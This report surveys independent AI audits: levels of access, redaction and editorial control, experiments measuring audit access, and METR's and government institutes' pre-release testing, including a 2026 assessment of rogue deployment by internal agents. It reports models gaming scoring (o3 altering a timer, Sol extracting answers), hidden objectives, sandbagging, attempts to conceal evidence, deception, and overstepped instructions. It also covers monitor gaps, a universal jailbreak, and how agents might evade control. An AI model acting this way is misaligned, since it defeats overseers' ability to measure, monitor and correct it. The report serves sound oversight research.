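# Access and reporting arrangements in independent audits of AI systems

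## Access, records and reports in an AI audit

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of its developer's practices, by a party outside the organisation that makes or uses it. It ends in a stated conclusion. Outsiders have long done comparable work on company accounts, food supply chains and consumer products, but the practice is new in AI. In January 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for it (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024). Developers, researchers and legislators have since tried several arrangements, which differ mainly in what the auditor may examine and who may read the result.

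*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs an audit can do, verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. For both, the auditor needs something to check against, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own published policy. The paper finds no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for "frontier" AI, roughly the general-purpose systems within a year of the best available. Partly for that reason, some organisations that test models call themselves evaluators rather than auditors.

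A company's own testing does not count as an independent audit, however careful it is. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams usually assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards hold, and that third parties may then confirm or supplement their work. Some companies also have an "internal audit" department that is kept separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider such departments independent. A company deciding whether its model is too risky to release also wants to release it quickly, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early.

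A regulator inspects under legal power, whereas an auditor's access usually rests on a contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed access powers for the European Commission that extend to "all levels of access granted to a provider's own employees". An auditor under contract has no such power, so if the company refuses access, the auditor can narrow the conclusion, record the refusal in the report, or withdraw from the audit. Some arrangements combine legal power and contract, since a law may require a company to hire a private auditor.

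### Levels of access

A developer might state that it monitors all internal use of its model. Internal use includes work by the company's staff and by its AI agents, which are programs in which the model carries out tasks largely by itself, such as writing code, running experiments, and training and checking other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why an outsider might want the statement checked. Internal agents may run with fewer guardrails than the public product, and some can reach production code or launch training runs. Developers monitor them with software, often another AI model, that reads the record of an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for review. Because the best monitors are expensive to run, companies often use cheaper ones broadly and keep the strong ones for riskier work. An auditor therefore needs to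 check both how much of the internal use is monitored and how strong the monitoring is.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The auditor can therefore test whether the model will attempt things a monitor ought to catch, such as writing working attack code, and so judge how much harm a gap in monitoring might do. But the auditor cannot tell whether there is a gap, because the model's outputs look the same whether the company records every internal session or none of them.

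Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its activations, architecture and weights (the numbers set by training), and allows the auditor to train it further. The auditor can then search for abilities that don't appear in ordinary use, and study whether the model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing. This is relevant to the word "monitor", since some monitors read the written reasoning, but it is still not relevant to "all". Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

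An auditor can check the statement only with outside-the-box access, meaning access to the source code, logs, training data, internal documents and staff around the model. Charnock and colleagues say an auditor of monitoring would want to see, among other things, the rules that send some traffic to strong monitors and some to weak ones, the code that decides whether an action counts as monitored traffic, the company's coverage figures and a sample of agent transcripts. Access to the live system is best, because the auditor can start an agent session and check whether it appears in the monitoring records.

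A monitoring coverage figure can mislead readers who don't know what the company counted. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. In July 2026, its internal models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during cybersecurity tests. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, the four kinds of access provide different evidence, and outside-the-box access does not include the other three. An auditor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot run even a simple test set. Nor can an auditor learn from the full weights how the company collected its data. For the monitoring statement, a month with the logs would be more useful than a year with the weights. If the statement were "our model cannot help a novice make a pathogen", access to the model would matter far more.

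Researchers disagree about how much black-box results are worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself, whereas documents only describe it. Queries are also easy to repeat and work regardless of how the system is built. Casper and colleagues counter that there are too many possible inputs to cover, that outsiders cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the tests can patch the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Both sides accept that deeper access lets auditors do more, and experimenters have begun to measure how much more.

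Papers use the access labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions but none of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would call this outside-the-box access. Papers also classify regulators differently. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) puts them at grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a regulator who arrives after an incident as the standard case of a black-box investigator, who depends on the provider's cooperation for anything deeper. Readers therefore learn little from a report that claims "grey-box access" unless it lists what the company handed over.

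### Records, systems and staff

Developers grant access to the model and access to the company separately, and can give much more of one than the other. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. Outside evaluators have had from under a week before a release to more than twenty working days. Broad access can lose its value in a short audit, because the auditor has no time to fix a broken test and run it again.

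An auditor can draw on three sources of evidence inside the company: documents, staff and direct tests of the live system. Documents show what the developer believes about its monitoring and how it reached that belief. They may reveal that a high catch rate came from tests with weak attacks, but the company wrote them, so they are not independent evidence. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as that a new tool went into use before anyone connected it to the monitor. However, they may censor themselves in front of the auditor or move awkward conversations to a channel the auditor cannot see. Direct tests depend least on the company's own account, though they can set off false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues conclude that most assessments will need all three sources, so that the auditor can check each against the others.

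In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access like that of its own staff. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026 and found a flaw in the company's monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

An auditor's conclusions should reflect the access and records the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, the auditor works for a few weeks, often through the same kind of interface that customers use, and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. If the company says it monitors all internal use, such an auditor could report little more than that the company's documents describe this monitoring. At the next level, the auditor works for months, gathers evidence first-hand, and might conclude that the sampled logs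 matched the policy. That conclusion would still assume that the sample was representative and that nobody was actively deceiving the auditor.

The third level requires continuous access over years and would catch most concealment. The fourth is meant to work even against a skilled, well-funded company that cheats. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an engagement at the lowest level to several million dollars a year at the top two.

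Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow the standards that financial auditors use when a client withholds material. If the company gives no adequate reason, they say, the auditor should draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

### Who reads the report

If the auditor finds that one group of internal agents escapes the monitor, the engineers need to know the exact fault and how to reproduce it. The board needs to know how serious the fault is and whether management has dealt with it. A regulator may want the evidence itself, to decide whether the company broke a rule or misled anyone. Customers and the public need the conclusion and enough detail about the auditor's access to judge how far to trust it.

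Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases a regulator. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted copy, and the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Anthropic already uses similar levels of access for its own safety reports. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's policy commits it to provide summaries to the public and to staff with regular clearance, and to share results with government entities, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Reports go to a legislature mainly in surveillance oversight, where an overseer such as the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports publicly and keeps some material for a confidential version.

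Charnock and colleagues describe a range of what the public can be told about an audit: nothing at all, a bare notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence and reasoning. They warn that a bare notice may do harm, because readers can wrongly assume that the result was good.

### Evidence that is also a secret

The evidence needed to prove an audit finding is often material that somebody has good reason to protect. The code that decides which agent sessions the monitor reads is the best evidence of a gap in monitoring, but someone could also use it to evade the monitor. Agent transcripts may contain unreleased research and employees' personal data. Brundage and colleagues also point to export controls, which can bar foreign nationals from seeing some information, and to the risk that an auditor who serves several rival companies will carry knowledge between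 them.

A company also takes a legal risk when it gives a document to an outsider, because a court may then be able to order the document's disclosure. A US federal court, for example, made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's forensic report on a data breach.

Other fields have ways to let outsiders inspect confidential material without taking it away. In patent lawsuits, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, with no copies removed and every inspection logged. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms" for sensitive figures. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI, including company-owned laptops and limits on which notes auditors may take out of the building. They also warn that a company that controls the auditor's notes has some control over the audit.

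These measures give auditors access but don't settle what they can report. One partial answer is to disclose the methods while withholding dangerous details. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites a paper in which its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but for withholding information such as data on chemical or biological hazards and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

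### Redaction and editorial control

Redaction removes text from a report before it reaches a given reader. Editorial control is the power to decide a report's conclusions and how they are worded. Suppose an auditor writes that a monitor misses sessions from a certain coding tool because it recognises traffic by a label that any user can change. If the company removes only the explanation, the public still learns that the monitor misses these sessions, but not how to evade it. If the company removes the whole sentence, it changes the report's conclusions, which is editorial control even if it is called redaction in the contract.

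Most proposals try to limit redactions by listing the permitted grounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a developer may remove text that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The weak point is "commercially sensitive", since almost any bad finding could hurt sales. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have the evaluator keep editorial control and publish a redaction statement, which says whether the removals matter to the conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let each one suppress results it dislikes.

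An honest redaction statement requires an independent reviewer who has seen both the redacted and unredacted texts. METR (2025) received both drafts when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models. However, a redaction statement covers only what was once in the text. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had no specific redactions to comment on. Anthropic's report still relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

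Audit terms also vary between engagements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four large developers gave METR what it described as "more editorial independence than in previous external evaluation engagements", and METR could publish without their approval. Some supporting context was still removed from the public version, with nothing to show where.

### Questions for each case

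Six questions make the arrangements comparable, whether the subject is an AI company or an intelligence agency.

1. Who grants access? A company that grants it by contract can decline to renew it. A right in statute lasts until the legislature changes the law.
2. Access to what? The answer should list the model, the systems around it, the documents and the staff separately, and say for how long.
3. Who may refuse a request, and must they give a reason? An auditor who has to report every refusal is in a stronger position than one who has to keep quiet about it.
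4. Who redacts, and on what grounds? It matters as well whether the auditor may say that a removal affected the conclusions.
5. Who receives the full text? If only the audited company does, nobody else can tell whether the public version is fair.
6. What follows from a bad finding? The matter may end with the company's own staff, or go to a named executive, to the board, or to a public authority that can order a remedy.

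## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Companies and auditors bargain over access because each additional kind exposes more of a company's secrets. Until recently, they had little evidence on how much additional access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks and found that the improvement depended on the task, with deeper access hardly helping in one of them.

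### The argument for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because it makes failures harder to find. An auditor who can read a model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, can work step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. With only black-box access, the auditor has to guess. Researchers developed some of the best attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using white-box access to an open model, then trying the attack on the closed one.

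Deeper access can also help to show that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's activations to check for traces of the user's politics. If the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of user apart, the model has little information it could use to tailor its answers. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a few examples, sometimes restores harmful abilities that the developer thought it had removed.

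Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none because it creates undeserved trust in a system. They based their arguments on earlier research into attacks and interpretability, and did not measure how much more an auditor would find with greater access.

A professional auditor of algorithms replied within weeks, in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The reply argues that an audit should determine whether a system is harming people, and that the engineers who repair the system should find the cause. It adds that auditors don't have to invent test inputs, because the company's historical data show how the system treated real people. But the company has to hand over those data, and sometimes does so only because a regulator insists. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, such records come closest to outside-the-box access. The two sides therefore disagree less than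 their titles suggest, and their main dispute is over whether an auditor needs the model's internals.

### Measuring access with a probe

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* left open when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote the paper, took up that question with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho. In their experiments, a "probe" stands in for the auditor. This small neural network receives whatever the auditor would see and produces the audit's answer, such as "this reply is a lie". The researchers train it on cases with known answers and score it on new ones.

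The experiments vary three resources: access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's final answer. Higher levels add the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer, then the activations of the hidden layers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has. Compute is the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, which measures how complicated a pattern the probe can learn. It doesn't include the compute needed to run the audited model.

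Goyal and colleagues trained probes at every combination of the three, 64 times each, with different random seeds. They then drew level curves, which join the combinations that give equally good audits. If 100 queries with access to a hidden layer lie on the same curve as 3,000 queries without it, an auditor can trade access for data at that rate. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, more queries don't improve the audit.

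The scores may understate what an auditor could achieve, since a better audit method might do more with the same resources. But the curves plot the best of the 64 runs, which inflates the scores slightly. The lie-detection scores below are averages over runs.

### Fairness gaps

Goyal and colleagues define a fairness gap as the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 55% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.10.

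An auditor needs a large sample to measure a gap in approval rates between two groups precisely. If the auditor submits 50 applicants from each group and the model approves about half of them, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so an auditor who measures a gap of 0.10 can't rule out a true gap of zero or of nearly 0.30. With 5,000 applicants per group, the standard error falls to 0.01, and the same measurement puts the true gap between about 0.08 and 0.12. With access to the activations, the auditor would learn more about how the model reached its first 100 decisions, but the sample would be no larger.

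The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They used 1,155 of the classifiers to train the probes and 253 to test them. Each probe estimated a classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries, split evenly between the groups, and the researchers compared the estimate with the gap they measured on 10,000 points.

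For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to every hidden layer, rather than the prediction alone, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave an accurate estimate.

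Access helped most when the auditor had many queries and a small probe, though even this effect may be partly an artefact. The probe's input grows with the number of queries, so the smallest probes could only have layers one or two neurons wide and could hardly have used the data well.

The professional auditor's reply to Casper and colleagues therefore holds for this kind of audit. It also means that a company can spoil a fairness audit by capping the number of queries, without refusing any access. Charnock and colleagues similarly say that rate limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results in tests for dangerous capabilities.

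### Falsified answers

This kind of fairness audit works only if the company returns the model's real answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says one strength of black-box audits is that their results match how the system behaves in practice. Goyal and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer cheats.

The researchers simulated a developer that receives a query, runs the model on a different input, and returns that result as if it belonged to the query. In the lending example, the auditor submits an applicant the model would reject, and the developer returns the result for a similar applicant it would approve. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They chose each substitute so that the decision flipped while the model's confidence stayed about the same. The probe had to distinguish honest answers from swapped ones.

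The probe's performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had more than the prediction.

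If the lender falsifies its answers, no amount of data can replace access. Even an auditor with 5,000 applicants per group will only get a precise measure of the gap in the false answers. This supports Casper and colleagues' warning that a developer can tailor a model's outputs to the test.

How much access the auditor needs depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a trial version of the experiment, the researchers did not match the confidence levels, and the raw score alone exposed nearly every swap. A company could also fake the activations, whereas the simulated developer always handed over genuine ones, even when they came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect several layers of activations to be harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not test a developer that tries to fake them.

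### Lies by language models

For lie detection, the researchers used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from the public dataset Liars' Bench. In them, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply without the instruction.

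Access again mattered most, but its benefit shrank quickly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Compute had little effect. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

More data could make up for missing access with some models but not others. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe. In the column without hidden layers, the probe had the reply and a summary of the reply's word probabilities.

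| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

For Qwen, thirty times as many transcripts helped the auditor far less than access to one hidden layer. For Gemma, the two helped about equally, and for Mistral, the extra transcripts helped more. An access rule based on the Qwen results would require more access than an auditor of Mistral needs to reach the same score, at least on this task.

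These high scores are all for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On three other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these settings, a user announces a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model picks a different letter from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on such lies, and the Llama probe did better with word probabilities (0.57) than with all the hidden layers (0.49). In another setting, where the model denies knowing an answer it knows, full access raised the score on Qwen from 0.63 to 0.87.

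Goyal and colleagues suspect that the hidden layers partly reflect the instruction to deceive, so a probe learns to detect the instruction as well as the lie. More training data made this slightly worse on average. This is a serious problem for auditors, who will seldom know beforehand what kind of lie to train the probe on.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three tasks the auditor knows what to look for. An auditing game is harder because researchers plant a behaviour in a model and a team tries to find it without being told what it is.

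In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to pursue high scores from its training process at the expense of the task it was given, and then to conceal this. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model through an interface.

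The result is weak evidence for Casper and colleagues' view. Only one team worked without the weights, and it also lacked the training data, so nobody can tell which of the two it needed. The same people cannot play the game again because they now know the answer.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a game in which auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on capability tests, and which were harmless decoys. According to the summary of the *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the auditors got one model out of five right with black-box techniques and lie-detecting probes, and two out of five once they could also fine-tune the models. The institute concluded that black-box methods were "largely ineffective" and that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. However, random guessing would have done about as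 well as the auditors did with their best access.

The results of *AuditBench* suggest the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of one language model and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat the game. The agent questioned a model, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

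The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confessing.

The agent often failed to use what the tools found. Some models had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. One white-box tool found activity related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

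This qualifies the case for white-box access, since an auditor who can't interpret activations may gain nothing from them. But it doesn't overturn the results of the two games with human auditors. The agent couldn't fine-tune the models or read their training data, which are kinds of access the more successful human auditors had. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. The best black-box tools also needed control over the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer and a company that grants "black-box access" may well not allow.

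### Limits of the experiments

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation experiments had five numerical inputs and three hidden layers. A bank's credit model may use hundreds of variables, and its applicants will not follow a simple synthetic distribution. The language models were of realistic size, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one audit task with ready-made transcripts, and their probes could not adapt each question to the previous answer.

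The researchers also knew the truth in every case. Training a probe required over a thousand classifiers with known gaps, or at least a hundred replies already labelled as honest or false. An auditor examining one unreleased model has no such examples. The auditor also cannot run the whole procedure to find out how much access to request, because the procedure requires every level of access from the start. Goyal and colleagues intend it for researchers, who would look for patterns that hold across many models.

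The organisers of the auditing games planted the behaviours, usually by narrow extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than faults that develop by themselves, so real faults could be harder to find.

None of these experiments varied access to a company's logs, internal documents or staff. Goyal and colleagues mention documentation, deployment logs and audit length as resources that later studies could add. For now, evidence of how much such access helps, for instance in checking a claim that a company monitors all internal use of its models, has to come from actual audits.

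## Testing before release and the 2026 assessment of four companies

Until 2026, most outside tests of frontier models took place shortly before release, when the developer invited an evaluator to test a near-final version through an interface. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators usually got black-box access and had days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the government institute UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025.

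An evaluator that depends on invitations can't freely choose which models to examine. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

The developer also had a say in what the evaluator published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers must keep confidential the outputs of unreleased models, their own work product and the terms of the contract, and they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its approval to those grounds. One excerpt exempts results obtained with the publicly released version of a model. If OpenAI had blocked publication of a test, a tester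 under that clause could repeat it after the release, but a warning would be less useful by then.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no money for this work, though it accepts free use of the models, including for its own research.

METR also restricts its own staff. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only the researchers on a test can see the model's outputs. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a company. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

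### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tests of two OpenAI models, 14 months apart, show how much its access improved. The work on o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, took 15 days. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, says METR tested earlier versions of the model. OpenAI shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret them.

METR estimated o3's "time horizon" at about an hour and a half, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person that long. METR also detected cheating in about 1% of o3's attempts. In one exercise, the model had to speed up code for a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, it instead tampered with the scoring function, for example by altering the timer so that the code appeared to finish almost at once.

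METR couldn't establish whether o3 was sandbagging. It saw no sign of this in the outputs, but sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show there, and METR thought that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR had also tested o3 only with simple "scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it expected higher scores with more effort.

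OpenAI gave METR more information a few months later. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

Access was broader still for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) lists the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (judging by the name, one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), a guide to OpenAI's coding-agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire on the company's practices. METR's summary doesn't give the length of the test.

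Even so, METR couldn't produce a usable time horizon, because the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated Sol's cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
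| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It instead based its main conclusion, that Sol could not fully automate AI research, on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Deeper access to the model would not have given METR a robust measurement, because its tasks were too easy to cheat on and some were too short for a model this capable.

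METR also couldn't tell whether OpenAI's models were learning to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving, and the company told METR about the incidents, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring, since monitors that catch clumsy misbehaviour might also catch something worse. But if the monitors caught much less misbehaviour in a later model, that model might be better behaved or only better at evading them. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't settle this, because that requires "deep access to internal systems".

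OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material. METR says it didn't change any conclusions or soften its tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

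### Government institutes

Government institutes have tested models on similar terms. OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to o3 and o4-mini for tests of cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, along with an early version of the safeguards. The US institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested only cyber and biological capabilities.

Government bodies have no automatic right to see a model under these arrangements. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only US organisations and UK AISI access to Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) noted reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had no access.

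Transformer also reported on UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month. The institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. UK AISI was unable to verify this, and OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was free to do. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of the fix.

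UK AISI publishes findings on named models, such as GPT-5.5, and on the field as a whole. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the capabilities and safeguards of language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

The US centre shares its results mainly within government. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified environments. This access can be deeper than a private evaluator gets. The stated aims are to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements by companies, and the announcement contains no commitment to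 publish the results.

Since then, the public has learned less. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader by then and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

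Government access can still delay a release. OpenAI held back the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol during what it called a "government access process". It described this as a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

### How the four-company assessment worked

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

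The companies first gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them, and to the models' raw chains of thought. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge what the models could do as agents. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The chains of thought helped METR judge how well monitoring could work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely to be effective.

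The companies also answered a questionnaire and gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. They reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved, and stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might lead a model to leave out whatever a monitor would object to. METR could run its own tests on the models, but it depended largely on the companies for information about their training methods. For Anthropic, METR could also draw on a separate stress test of the company's monitoring, which had found weaknesses.

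METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company could decide which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could have details removed or made anonymous. METR wrote the public report from what remained. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft without asking for their approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR states at the start of the public report that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR had seen the unredacted facts, but readers can't check this claim without the private reports.

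METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

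### Why METR assessed companies

Testing before release comes too late for some of these risks. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public can use them. By early 2026, agents were doing a significant amount of engineering work at the companies that developed them. An agent with access to a company's code could cause harm there months before its release, or even if the company never releases it.

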